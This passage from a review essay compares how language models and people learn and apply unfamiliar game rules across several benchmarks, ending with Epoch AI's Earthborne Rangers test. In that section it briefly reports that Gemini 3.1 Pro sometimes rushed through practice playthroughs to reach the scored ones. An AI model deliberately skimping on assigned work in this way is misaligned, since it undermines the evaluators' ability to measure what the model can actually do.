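| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.8% | 13.3% | 8.0% |

When rules went against common sense, people's scores fell by 13 percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's fell by 49. The drop for people suggests that these levels were somewhat harder for anyone, but it is far too small to explain Gemini's. Xu and colleagues report that models kept treating walls as obstacles even when a rule made them passable. DeepSeek's results are less clear because it often reached its 16,000-token limit on the harder levels and may have run out of tokens before finishing.

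The wording in this test was more misleading than "openvessel", since "lava" suggests the opposite of what the rule says. However, the test measured planning, not whether moves were legal. A player of Baba Is You can press any arrow key at any time, so a model that misunderstands a rule gets stuck or loses rather than making an illegal move.

Xu and colleagues also argue that larger models are worse at setting aside the usual meaning of a word. They took the probability a model gave to the next word that followed from the stated rule and subtracted the probability it gave to the word that fitted common sense. The difference was −0.18 for Llama-3-70B, so it gave the common-sense word a higher probability, and by a wider margin than the smaller 8B version did. But larger models were not always worse at solving levels. With step-by-step reasoning, the 72-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5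 solved 20% of the levels that went against common sense, compared with 7% for the 7-billion-weight version. The models did better when they wrote the rules as a program.

### The same puzzle game in 2026

Newer models are much better at Baba Is You. *Baba is Agent* tested models on the first eight levels of the published game in May 2026. In one level, the walls seem to enclose the player, but no rule makes them solid. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro solved it, and GPT-5.5 gave up. Two months later, *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, by Migdał and Grabowski, gave models three attempts at each of the eight levels. GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved every level on all three attempts. A year earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 had finished only the first level.

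The same GPT-5.5 model did better in July than in May because the test conditions changed. Migdał and Grabowski allowed up to an hour per attempt instead of twenty minutes, and their harness let models try moves, see what changed, undo them and start again.

The next stage of the game has fifteen levels. Migdał (2026), in *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*, reports that by August four models had solved all of them except one bonus level: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, solved eight.

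For comparison, Migdał and Grabowski timed a streamer who had played the game live on the day it came out. He was still about four times as fast as Claude Fable 5 and thirteen times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol, and he solved the bonus level that both models missed. But one streamer is a small sample, and he played the levels in order and learned from each, while the models started every level afresh.

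The levels and their solutions have been online for years, so the models could have seen them in training. Migdał and Grabowski used Claude Fable 5 to search 522 successful runs for signs of this. They found that models recognised the game from the board alone but seldom recalled anything useful about a particular level. In one run, the model produced a walkthrough for the wrong level, then solved the puzzle by searching for a solution.

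These runs don't show whether counterintuitive rules still cause as much trouble, because the published game has no matched sets of levels with and without such rules. Nobody appears to have repeated Xu and colleagues' test, or the one with game descriptions, on the models released in autumn 2026. Those models would probably do much better on both, given that ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games that come without instructions. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't require models to list every legal move, and failing to do that was Gemini 2.5 Pro's main weakness in chess.

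## How do models and people compare at games invented for the test?

Models may have read about chess and Baba Is You, and people may have played them, so these games are weaker tests of learning from rules. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a game, giving people and models the same rules, and comparing how well they play.

Ying, Collins and colleagues argue for this method in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025). They say the structure of the game has to be new, because if only the look or starting position of a known game changes, a player can reuse old knowledge or rely on a published walkthrough. The game also has to be easy for ordinary people to learn, so that the model's results can be compared with theirs. Their ideal games make players discover some of the rules by experiment, but they would also include games with written instructions.

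They warn that a game becomes less novel as players gain experience with it, and recommend a process that keeps producing new games instead of a fixed set. An invented game can still conflict with what players already expect. In one game from *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which hides its rules, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, not by working hard.

Inventing a game rules out memory of its positions, but not of similar games. A game that only looks new may not rule out either. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe as a game about the numbers 1 to 9, in which three numbers that add up to 15 make a winning line. The numbers fit into a 3 × 3 grid where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so the two games are the same. Models played the disguised game about as well as ordinary tic-tac-toe, and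 their written reasoning shows that they often recognised it from the rules alone.

### Games written by a model

In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model, OpenAI's o1, invent 1,000 two-player games. It wrote a rulebook and a program to run each one, at a total cost of $1,162. The researchers then removed games whose programs crashed, games that ran past 100 moves, and games with too many possible moves to train an opponent. After a final check that the opponents were beatable, 126 games remained, and these make up the collection called gg-bench.

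A new game has no expert players, so Verma and colleagues trained opponents by self-play, in which a program improves by playing against earlier versions of itself. Each program trained for a million steps and, during a match, simulated 100 continuations before each move. The researchers saved four versions of each program during training and had them play one another, six matches per pair. They kept a game only if one version beat another more than 80% of the time, and the losing version became the models' opponent. With so few matches per pair, some games may have met this threshold by luck.

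In Isolation, players take turns claiming squares on a line of thirteen, and nobody may claim a square next to one already taken. A player who leaves the opponent without a legal move wins. The first player can always win by taking the middle square and then mirroring the opponent's moves, for example by answering square 3 with square 11. The rules don't mention this strategy, so a player has to find it. Mathematicians have long studied the same game under the name Dawson's chess, so a generated game isn't necessarily new.

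Each model played every game 30 times. The four models that answered without long reasoning won between 7.4% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 9.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) of their games on average. The three reasoning models won 31.1% (o3-mini), 32.5% (DeepSeek-R1) and 36.3% (o1, which had written the games).

These figures measure strategy more than the ability to follow rules. On every turn, the harness gave the model the rules, the board and a list of legal moves. If the model chose a move that wasn't on the list, the harness asked again. Invalid moves caused only a small share of GPT-4o's failures, and most of the rest were ordinary defeats. One game that o1 lost was Cross Over, in which each side tries to move a piece along a track into the other's territory. o1 traded pieces in the middle of the track, left one of its own on the starting square for the whole game, and let an opposing piece move past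 its undefended back line.

Verma and colleagues report no human win rates, so their study doesn't show how the models compare with people. They played ten of the games themselves to check that the programs matched the rulebooks. A person who had just read the rules might also lose most games to a program that had practiced for hundreds of thousands of steps.

Newer models have done much better on a different set of generated games. For *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that assembles two-player betting card games related to poker. They generated 2,000 playable games and picked 50 that differed as much as possible from one another. One of the 50 uses only eight cards. A player may peek at an opposing card, with a 50% risk of having to pay a chip. At the end, each king takes three points off a hand and a pair of jacks adds three. Twelve models played more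 than 40,000 matches with the rulebook in the prompt and, again, a list of legal moves.

For 27 of the games, the researchers could calculate an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A model that plays both sides of the same deals against these strategies can at best break even in the long run. The five leading models broke even to within about a quarter of a chip per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, chose a move that lost it nothing in 99.1% of the decisions the researchers could check.

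A model can break even in this way by avoiding mistakes, without being able to exploit a weak opponent. The games that separated the models most were also too large to solve. Still, near-perfect play from a rulebook is far better than the win rates on gg-bench, even allowing for the differences between the games. After the tournament, Shadarevian and colleagues found that some rulebooks left out details and that twelve misstated when a player pays a hidden cost. In reruns with the corrected text, no model moved by more than one place in the ranking. *GENSTRAT* has no human players either.

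### A tournament with friends and family

A small experiment on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI, did include people. In *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*, Taylor Lunt (2025) invented three board games modelled on classic ones: Fantastical Chess on chess, Shove on Go, and Hugs and Kisses on Connect 4. Lunt designed them so that skill at the classic game wouldn't carry over.

Each pair of the six players met once in each of the six games, for a total of 90 matches. Four players were OpenAI models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and one was a program that picked random legal moves. The sixth was a team of five people, all friends and relatives of Lunt's. No person played the same game twice, so that nobody could learn from one match to the next. A win was worth one point and a draw half a point, so a player could score at most five points in each game.

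| Game | People | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Go (9 × 9 board) | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Connect 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Classic games together | 14 | 13 | 4.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Fantastical Chess | 4.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shove | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Hugs and Kisses | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
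| New games together | 9.5 | 14 | 9.5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| All games | 23.5 | 27 | 14 | 12 | 5.5 | 8 |

Lunt expected the models to do worse at the new games, where they couldn't rely on memorised strategies, but they didn't. GPT-5 scored 13 points on the classic games and 14 on the new ones, while the people's score fell from 14 to 9.5. Lunt concludes that GPT-5 hadn't memorised enough about chess for it to matter. In one game, it spent hours trying and failing to force a checkmate with a queen and a knight.

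The result is based on few matches. A match between two models always adds one point to the models' combined score, so that score can change only through their matches against the people and the random player. The models played 24 of these matches in the classic games, scoring 10 points, and 24 in the new games, scoring 12.5. Two-thirds of the people's decline came from Hugs and Kisses, where they scored three points fewer than in Connect 4 and fewer than the random player. In the other two new games, the people scored 8.5 points and GPT-5 scored 9.

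People did lead in the two chess-like games, by 9.5 points to 8. Lunt had also predicted this, on the theory that models have improved at "shallow thinking", such as looking a few moves ahead, but not at the "deep thinking" needed to discover strategies in a complex game. The models' blunders in these games amused the participants, as when GPT-4.1 lost its queen to an opponent with only a king left.

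A lead of 1.5 points over ten matches is weak support for a general theory, and the models tested are now old. The best model on ChessBenchLLM's list plays ordinary chess at the level of a strong club player, so it would almost certainly beat Lunt's participants, most of whom had never played before. Nobody appears to have tested the models of autumn 2026 on Fantastical Chess.

The tournament is also weak evidence about illegal moves, because Lunt's prompts included the rules, the earlier positions and a list of legal moves, and a player forfeited only after more than 20 illegal attempts in a row. The limit of one game per person made the test a fair measure of play straight from the rules, but it left out much of people's ability to learn through play. One participant kept losing her own pieces by accident in Shove, then worked out a strategy and won the match. Lunt expected people to pull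 further ahead with more games, and *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) found that people improved more steadily than language agents over repeated games.

### Judging a game before playing it

Lunt's results depend on how well each player moves. Researchers can also ask a player to read the rules and judge the game. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* asked language models how likely each outcome was and how much fun the game would be for each of the 121 variants of tic-tac-toe from Collins and colleagues' study. Answers to the first question give an expected payoff for the player who starts, which measures how fair the game is. About twenty people had answered each question for each game before playing it, and each model answered twenty times.

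For 78 of the games, the researchers could estimate the payoff under perfect play, which is always a win, a draw or a loss. The table shows how closely the average judgments tracked that payoff and how often they were within half a point of it.

| Who judged | Variation explained (R²) | Within half a point |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.62 | 69% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 0.38 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.43 | 64% |
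| o1 | 0.50 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 84% |
| o3 | 0.71 | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 88% |

By 2025, the best models judged the fairness of an unfamiliar game more accurately than people who had just read its rules. To do this, a model has to understand how each game is won and what follows from that. But the models' judgments, like the human results on these games, show little about the ability to work out which moves are legal.

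The most accurate model did not agree best with people. Among OpenAI's models, agreement with people rose from GPT-4 through o1 to o3, then fell with GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was closer to perfect play. o3's judgments resembled those of the Intuitive Gamer, the computer model of a beginner who imagines a few quick games, while GPT-5's were more like those of a program that searches far ahead. Beginners misjudge some games, so a model that judges every game correctly must disagree with them about those games. The researchers could get o3 to answer more like a perfect player by changing its instructions, but found it harder to make GPT-5 answer like a novice.

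A model can give an answer similar to a person's without reaching it the same way. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes played out a game move by move, but more often it compared the game with a known one or tried to calculate the payoff. The reasoning models also showed no clear tendency to reason longer about games that differed more from tic-tac-toe.

Models were less consistent on the question about fun. Those that reasoned before answering generally matched people better than those that didn't, but more advanced models weren't reliably better than older ones. This may be partly because models and people had to decide for themselves what makes a game fun. The models' written reasoning nearly always covered how challenging and how strategic a game was, but whether it was balanced came up in 86% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and only 48% of Llama 3.1 70B's. People also disagreed with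 each other. Their opinions of one game split into two groups, and GPT-5's repeated answers showed the same split, while most other models' answers didn't.

### Comparisons with people in 2026

In several studies from 2026, people and models played the same games, and neither was consistently better, even at simple games that were already known. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that people beat models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, in which each player secretly divides 100 troops among nine states. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against simple programs, probably because they detected patterns in the programs' play sooner, but people eventually caught up.

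*RuleSmith* (2026) used a strategy game built for the study. Three of the paper's authors each played 40 games against small open models with 2 and 8 billion weights, and they won 103 of the 120. Most of their losses came in their first games, before they paid attention to the scoring rules. They weren't typical beginners, since they had helped write the paper, but they still overlooked the scoring at first. This fits the experiments on goal neglect, in which people knew a rule but didn't use it.

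The largest gap in people's favour comes from video games. For *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 built 100 short games based on popular titles from the Apple App Store and Steam, and people tested and refined them. The 106 participants each played ten games, for two minutes per game. The seven models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, received a description of each game and recent screenshots. Because the models can't react in real time, the test software paused the game every second so they could choose their next actions. The best model reached 8.5% of the typical human score.

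The averaging method makes that figure sound worse than it is. The researchers set the median human score in each game to 100, counted anything below 1 as 1, and took the geometric mean, which a few very low scores can pull down sharply. A model that made no progress in 35 of the games and reached 27% of the human median in the other 65 would average 8.5 (27^0.65 ≈ 8.5). The real results were roughly similar, with almost no progress in 30–40% of games and 10–30% of the human score in most of the others.

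Even so, the models were far behind, but the games also required players to interpret moving images and time their actions, so the gap doesn't show how well models follow written rules. Video games were still difficult for models in November 2026, when *Game2Player* (2026) reported that the strongest commercial models made only about 60% of the possible progress on one of its game collections.

Text games remove the difficulties of sight and speed. For *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) designed 70 such games by hand. The player sees a short string of characters and a few possible actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses, and in another, knaves start telling the truth when knights outnumber them. Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18.

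For each of the 70 games, at least one person won at the first attempt. This result counts a game as solved if anyone solved it, and many of the players were puzzle enthusiasts, so it doesn't show that a typical person would win all 70. The models that played without extra tools scored 57 by a similar method, which used the best model for each game.

Battleday and colleagues then gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from February 2026, a short written description of each game's rules and how to win, without any advice on strategy. The model won 69 of the 70 games and almost stopped using the practice mode, in which players can experiment freely. Its main obstacle had therefore been finding out the rules.

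Togelius and colleagues are much more pessimistic in the paper that NYU Tandon summarised. They write, in a passage quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, that a language model facing an unfamiliar game meets "almost certain failure". That fits the results on *AI GameStore* far better than those on *DiG-bench*, where Claude Opus 5 won most of the games even without the rules. With the rules, Gemini failed at only one of 70 games, so nobody could do much better. But Battleday and colleagues never gave people the written rules, so nobody knows how often people would win with them, or how many fewer steps people or models would need.

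## What happens with a long rulebook and repeated play?

Many board games have rulebooks much longer than the short descriptions in *DiG-bench*, and their owners expect to play a few times before they understand the rules properly. Players can overlook more rules when the rulebook is long, but they can also notice and correct their mistakes as they play again.

### Learning from a long text

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, published CL-bench, a test of context learning. Specialists prepared 500 long texts and wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on the information in them. For example, one text sets out the legal system of a fictional country, and the model has to decide cases under it. Others contain invented game rules, new programming languages or product manuals. For the tasks about rules, the model reads an average of about 12,200 tokens (roughly 9,000 words)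 and a maximum of 62,200 tokens.

The specialists invented some of the material, altered some existing material, and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. To check that models couldn't rely on what they already knew, Dou and colleagues gave a model the tasks without the texts, and it solved fewer than 1% of them. Some texts also contradict what a model has learned, because they change scientific or mathematical definitions.

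Each task has 16.6 yes-or-no criteria on average, and an answer has to meet all of them. A mostly correct answer gets no credit, as with listing every legal move in chess. The best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of tasks. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, with independent errors, would solve about the same share of tasks with 17 criteria (0.92¹⁷ ≈ 0.24). But errors probably cluster in the answers that a model gets badly wrong, so GPT-5.1 may have met well below 92% of the criteria.

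The ten models, all set to reason before answering, solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The table shows five of the models. The last three columns give shares of each model's failed answers, and they add up to more than 100% because many answers failed in several ways.

| Model (late 2025) | Solved, all tasks | Solved, rule systems | Ignored part of the text | Misused the text | Format error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
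| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 23.7% | 55.3% | 61.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 19.0% | 56.0% | 66.0% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 17.2% | 59.3% | 65.4% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 17.7% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 13.8% | 66.1% | 60.0% | 38.4% |

Rule systems were about as hard as the other material, but the category includes laws and regulations, technical standards, programming syntax and mathematical formalisms as well as game mechanics. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. GPT-5.1's average on the other four kinds, including games, must therefore have been below 23.7%, and about 20% or less if the five kinds are similar in size. Most models solved under 15% of the tasks on mathematical formalisms.

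Dou and colleagues suggest that the legal texts are easier because they resemble reference manuals, in which the model has to find the right provision and apply it. A game's rulebook also resembles a manual, but several of its rules may apply to a single position at once. Models did worst when they had to discover a pattern in data or work inside a simulated environment, solving 11.8% of these tasks on average. As in *DiG-bench*, having written rules helps.

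### Overlooking a rule and misapplying it

The gap between stronger and weaker models is larger in noticing the relevant information than in using it. Misuse, which means applying the information wrongly, appears in 60–66% of every model's failures, and Dou and colleagues conclude that it stays high regardless of ability. But stronger models also fail less often, so misuse as a share of all answers falls from about 52% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 47% for GPT-5.1. Ignoring part of the text falls further, from about 57% to 42%.

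In one task, a user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods by drone and told the model to skip the safety checks with a command called `force_launch_override()`. The manual in the prompt doesn't include that command, but it does include one for requesting airspace, which the law in this invented setting requires. Gemini 3 Pro refused the made-up command and offered a safer procedure, but it left out the airspace request and didn't fill in which drone to send or where. Its explanation even mentioned an error code from the manual that pointed to the need for that request. This resembles both the atomic chess games, in which models refuted a move and then played it, and goal neglect in people.

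Format errors also count as failures, and more than a third of GPT-5.1's failed answers contained one. Some of those answers may have been otherwise correct, but even if all of them were, GPT-5.1 would have solved only about 51% of the tasks (23.7% plus 35.3% of the remaining 76.3%). The format was also part of the instructions, so a format error breaks a stated rule, though one that matters little to whether a model could play a game.

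GPT-5.1 graded the answers, including its own. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max agreed with its verdicts more than 90% of the time, and people who checked 100 graded answers found it over 90% accurate. These checks are reassuring about whether GPT-5.1 favoured its own answers, but because the best model solves under a quarter of the tasks, a grading error rate of even a few per cent could shift the scores noticeably.

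More reasoning helped GPT-5.1 only a little, raising its score from 21.2% on low effort to 23.7% on high. In chess, GPT-5 gained far more from moderate reasoning, but that gain was measured against almost no reasoning. GPT-5.2 matched or trailed the older GPT-5.1 on several kinds of task and scored 5.6 percentage points lower overall. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 often broke constraints stated in the text and lost track of long arguments. Longer inputs lowered the scores of all the models they tested for this effect, most steeply for Claude Opus 4.5.

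These results describe models that are now about a year old. Epoch AI tracks the benchmark using its public leaderboard. LLM Stats' *CL-bench*, an undated page on a site that collects scores, lists only MiniMax M3, at 20.5%, and one score is little evidence of how the leading models of autumn 2026 perform. CL-bench also doesn't compare models with people. Dou and colleagues describe context learning as something people do naturally, but the experiments on human rule-following give reason to doubt that someone who had just read 9,000 words of new rules would meet all 17 criteria.

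### A board game with ten attempts

CL-bench tests models with questions about a set of rules, which is easier in one respect than playing a whole game by them, and it includes no practice games. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test in which models play whole games and get practice games. Earthborne Rangers is a board game, played almost entirely with cards, in which a player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and pursues missions. Epoch AI chose it because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it and requires very little spatial reasoning.

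The test covers the first five in-game days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25. Those five days take an experienced person two to four hours. A player can achieve up to 21 objectives in that time by completing missions, unlocking rewards and triggering certain notable events. The model has a shortened rulebook in its prompt and can also open the full rulebook and a glossary, look up cards and consult the map, but it has to find out for itself which achievements count.

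In the current version, a model plays the game ten times. It is told that the first eight playthroughs are practice and only the last two count, and its score is the better of those two. Practice doesn't change the model's weights, so anything it learns has to reach later games through its prompt. The conversation outgrows the prompt several times in each playthrough, and the software then condenses it into a summary (compaction). To keep specific information, the model has to write it in a folder of notes.

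### How fatigue shortens the day

In many games, damage reduces a player's health points, but in Earthborne Rangers each point of fatigue moves a card from the top of the player's deck to a separate stack, and the day ends when the deck runs out. A player with ten cards in the deck who takes three points of fatigue is down to seven, with fewer cards to use and less time before the day ends. An expert deals with threatening creatures first, using few resources, and then goes after an objective. In July 2026, models often pursued the objective instead and took the fatigue.

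Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gives the average fatigue per round and the number of rounds it leaves in a day:

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The figures fit a simple formula:

rounds per day = 24 ÷ (1 + fatigue per round)

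A player starts with 24 cards, and the 1 in the formula presumably stands for the card drawn each round regardless of fatigue. Under this formula, even modest fatigue greatly reduces the number of rounds. The models closed almost half the gap between random play and the expert in fatigue taken, but only a quarter of the gap in rounds left. A model that halved its fatigue from 2.1 to 1.05 would gain about four rounds a day.

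The fatigue rule is easy to state, and nothing suggests models were unable to repeat it. But to act on it, a player has to keep weighing a small loss now against a shorter day later. The test counts objectives, so it doesn't measure how often a model tried something the rules forbid.

### No improvement in July 2026

Epoch AI had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play the game 30 times in a row, and none of them improved. Models had become modestly better at the game over the previous year, but only because newer ones started from a higher level.

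The models played at least as well as a beginner would. Epoch AI's rough guess was that most new players would score between 0 and 8 on their first attempt, towards the lower end, because the rules take a couple of hours to absorb. The expert figure of 20, the only other human score used for comparison at that point, came from one experienced player's recollections.

One reason for the lack of progress was that models tried few strategies. Before each playthrough, a player builds a deck by choosing among four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which makes 32 broad types. The strongest deck may be able to score twice as much as the weakest. Players had good reason to experiment, since they got eight or more practice games that didn't count, but models used a single type in 50–100% of those games. Claude Opus 4.8 tried far fewer decks than the older Claude Opus 4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro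 sometimes rushed through practice, ending playthroughs 21 to 24 as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted.

Epoch AI also gave models a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. The guide added between 2 and 3.5 objectives, depending on the model, but still left them far behind the expert. Good notes should have helped more if poor notes had been the only obstacle, so the models evidently had trouble acting on advice as well as producing it.

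Epoch AI later replaced the guide with one that recommends a particular deck and lists explicit steps for a high score, and the new guide had a larger effect. Following steps requires less judgment than applying a principle such as "avoid fatigue", so someone could do well with the new guide without understanding the game any better.

Epoch AI concluded that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions", meaning the kinds of material they learned from. It acknowledged that a different set-up might lead to better play, although its informal trials with code and other harnesses made no significant difference.

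### What the auditors objected to

At the end of July, Generality Labs, an auditing organisation hired by Epoch AI, reviewed the original version of the test. The auditors praised it as a game benchmark but had doubts about it as a test of learning. They wrote that it "may measure continual learning" but is weaker because it doesn't bring out what models can do. They found that models left contradictions in their notes, which they filled with anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. They recommended making models reorganise their notes at intervals, warning them before each compaction, letting them play many more games and using the same compaction method for all models.

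Epoch AI accepted much of the reasoning but adopted few of the suggestions. It wanted to measure models as people normally use them, and it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability being tested. It tried 18 playthroughs instead of ten, but the extra games made little difference and cost a lot. It also fixed a bug the auditors had found in the game software.

Epoch AI's choice makes sense for someone who wants to know whether a model will learn a new job with no special help. But the July result shows only that models didn't learn from repeated play when they had to manage their own notes, not that they were incapable of it. People don't face anything quite like compaction in the middle of a game.

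Settings like this can change scores a lot. In August, Epoch AI compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction at a much higher threshold. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the 250,000-token threshold. That gain equals nearly three objectives, about as much as the first strategy guide had added. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the 250,000-token threshold than with the higher one.

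The auditors also suggested switching off notes or compaction to see whether learning depended on them. Epoch AI judged this impractical for such a long game and instead added runs that give a model only two playthroughs and tell it to score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is the score after eight practice games minus the score from these shorter runs. It shows whether practice helped, but Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't separate the effect of notes from that of compaction. At the time of the audit, learning scores were close to zero or negative.

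### The human players

From 15 July to 15 August 2026, Epoch AI ran a proper comparison with people. It recruited 15 participants through the personal and professional contacts of the test's creators. The participants' experience of games in general, and of this one, varied. They played on a text-based website built on the same game software, with some changes to make it more bearable, and had nearly the same information as the models. Epoch AI strongly discouraged them from looking for help online. It paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a 25% bonus for a score of at least 10, which it labelled "better than AI", and another 25% for at least 15.

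Epoch AI excluded two participants who dropped out early. The best of the remaining 13 achieved all 21 objectives. The benchmark's page shows the average only as a line on a chart.

The participants knew the researchers, some had played the game before, and they were willing to spend dozens of hours on it for money, so they weren't typical buyers of a board game. Leaving out the two who quit may also have raised the average, if they quit because they were doing badly. Participants could end their practice early if they announced beforehand that the next two games would count. Still, this is one of the few experiments in which people and models had the same long rulebook and the same number of attempts.

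Measuring how much the people learned was harder. A person who has played ten times can't play as if for the first time, so Epoch AI subtracted the better score of the first two games from the better score of the last two. The participants knew that their early games wouldn't count. If they used those games to explore, their early scores would be too low and they would seem to have learned more than they did. Epoch AI read records of the games and found no one treating the early ones as throwaways.

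### One very strong card

Epoch AI now reports that GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, scores above the human median on average and occasionally matches the best person's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model also needed fewer actions than people to carry out solutions in games without instructions.

At least part of the jump in Earthborne Rangers came from one card. Epoch AI's page for Benjamin Ou, one of the test's creators, summarises a 7 October update reporting that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting the card. The card let a player bypass much of the game, including the need to limit fatigue and travel efficiently. Earlier models had used it without recognising how much it could do.

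Epoch AI banned the card and removed every mention of it from the rules and reference material because it wanted to measure learning in general, not whether a model could find "one weird trick". GPT-6 Astra's published score comes from a run without the card. When Epoch AI reran several other leading models under the ban, their scores hardly changed. It replaced the published scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 with results from runs without the card, and left the scores of all earlier models unchanged.

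Exploiting the card was within the rules, and the best human player did it too. Finding such a move requires working out what a card's text implies for the rest of the game, which is part of playing well from written rules. But a model that wins this way may still be bad at the parts of the game the card lets it skip, so both versions of the test are useful. Banning the card also makes the comparison with the best human player slightly unfair to newer models, because that player's 21 objectives came in games that allowed the card.

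The same update includes results for teams of models. Epoch AI had noticed that single models kept trying the same strategies, so it let a lead model divide practice games among up to four helpers.

### When practice began to help

The learning scores also rose, and they are better evidence of learning from practice than a high score, since a model with a high score may have played well from the start. By October 2026, Epoch AI had found that, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Other leading models gained two or three. Epoch AI also observed that more capable models kept better notes.

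In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Claude Opus 5.5 had already gained five objectives, but only in one setting, which may be why Ou doesn't include it. If Ou's comparison with people uses the two learning scores described above, it may understate how close the models are to people, because the human score is more likely to be inflated.

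These gains answer part of the auditors' criticism, because a test that made learning impossible couldn't have produced them. Epoch AI changed the test over the summer, for example by telling models more clearly that they must discover the objectives themselves, but these changes can't easily explain the gains if the long and short runs used the same version. It is less clear why the newer models learn. In July, Epoch AI thought it plausible that focused training on games of this kind would raise scores, and that AI companies hadn't made it a priority. If companies have since trained their models this way, the improvement might not carry over to very different tasks.

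### Practice in other games and tasks

An August 2026 experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests that repeated play helps people plan ahead. In the experiment, 32 students played 709 matches across three competitive games, and the researchers examined how they chose their moves rather than how often they won (Fukai 2026, *Guo ら*). Over about ten matches, most students moved away from whatever brought the largest immediate gain and began to look further ahead. On measures specific to each game, 11 of 12, 10 of 11 and 8 of 9 students improved.

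Four AI agents designed to improve themselves made only brief and patchy progress. The agents reflected on their games, but Guo and colleagues conclude that they struggled to turn those reflections into lasting changes in behaviour. This is consistent with the results from Earthborne Rangers, where models gained little from a strategy guide.

Agents have done better at other kinds of work. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* reports on long runs in which agents could keep interacting with a task and improving their results. Average performance closely followed a rising S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time (R² = 0.998), and the speed of learning doubled about every three months across model generations. Because the curve is an average, agents may still have learned nothing on some tasks. The tasks were also designed to give agents useful feedback as they worked, whereas a player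 of Earthborne Rangers may take hours to find out that a deck was a bad choice.

Newer models have also improved quickly at Slay the Spire, a computer card game. On 14 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that leading models were winning more than 90% of games on the easiest setting and up to 20% on the hardest. A few months earlier, leading models could barely win at all. But the game is popular and there is a great deal of advice about it online, so these wins are weaker evidence of learning from a rulebook than the gains in Earthborne Rangers.

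## Does it help a model to write the rules down as a program?

In most of the tests so far, models had to apply the rules again at every move. A model can instead read the rules once and write a program that applies them for the rest of the game. The program lists the legal moves and works out the position after each one, and a search procedure uses it to choose a move. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the name "code world model" for such a program. Running one was 10,000 to a million times as fast as using a language model to predict each new state.

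Writing the rules down as a program works very well for games with clear rules. It also concentrates the difficulty in translating the rules, where a mistake will affect every game the program plays.

### The altered knight as code

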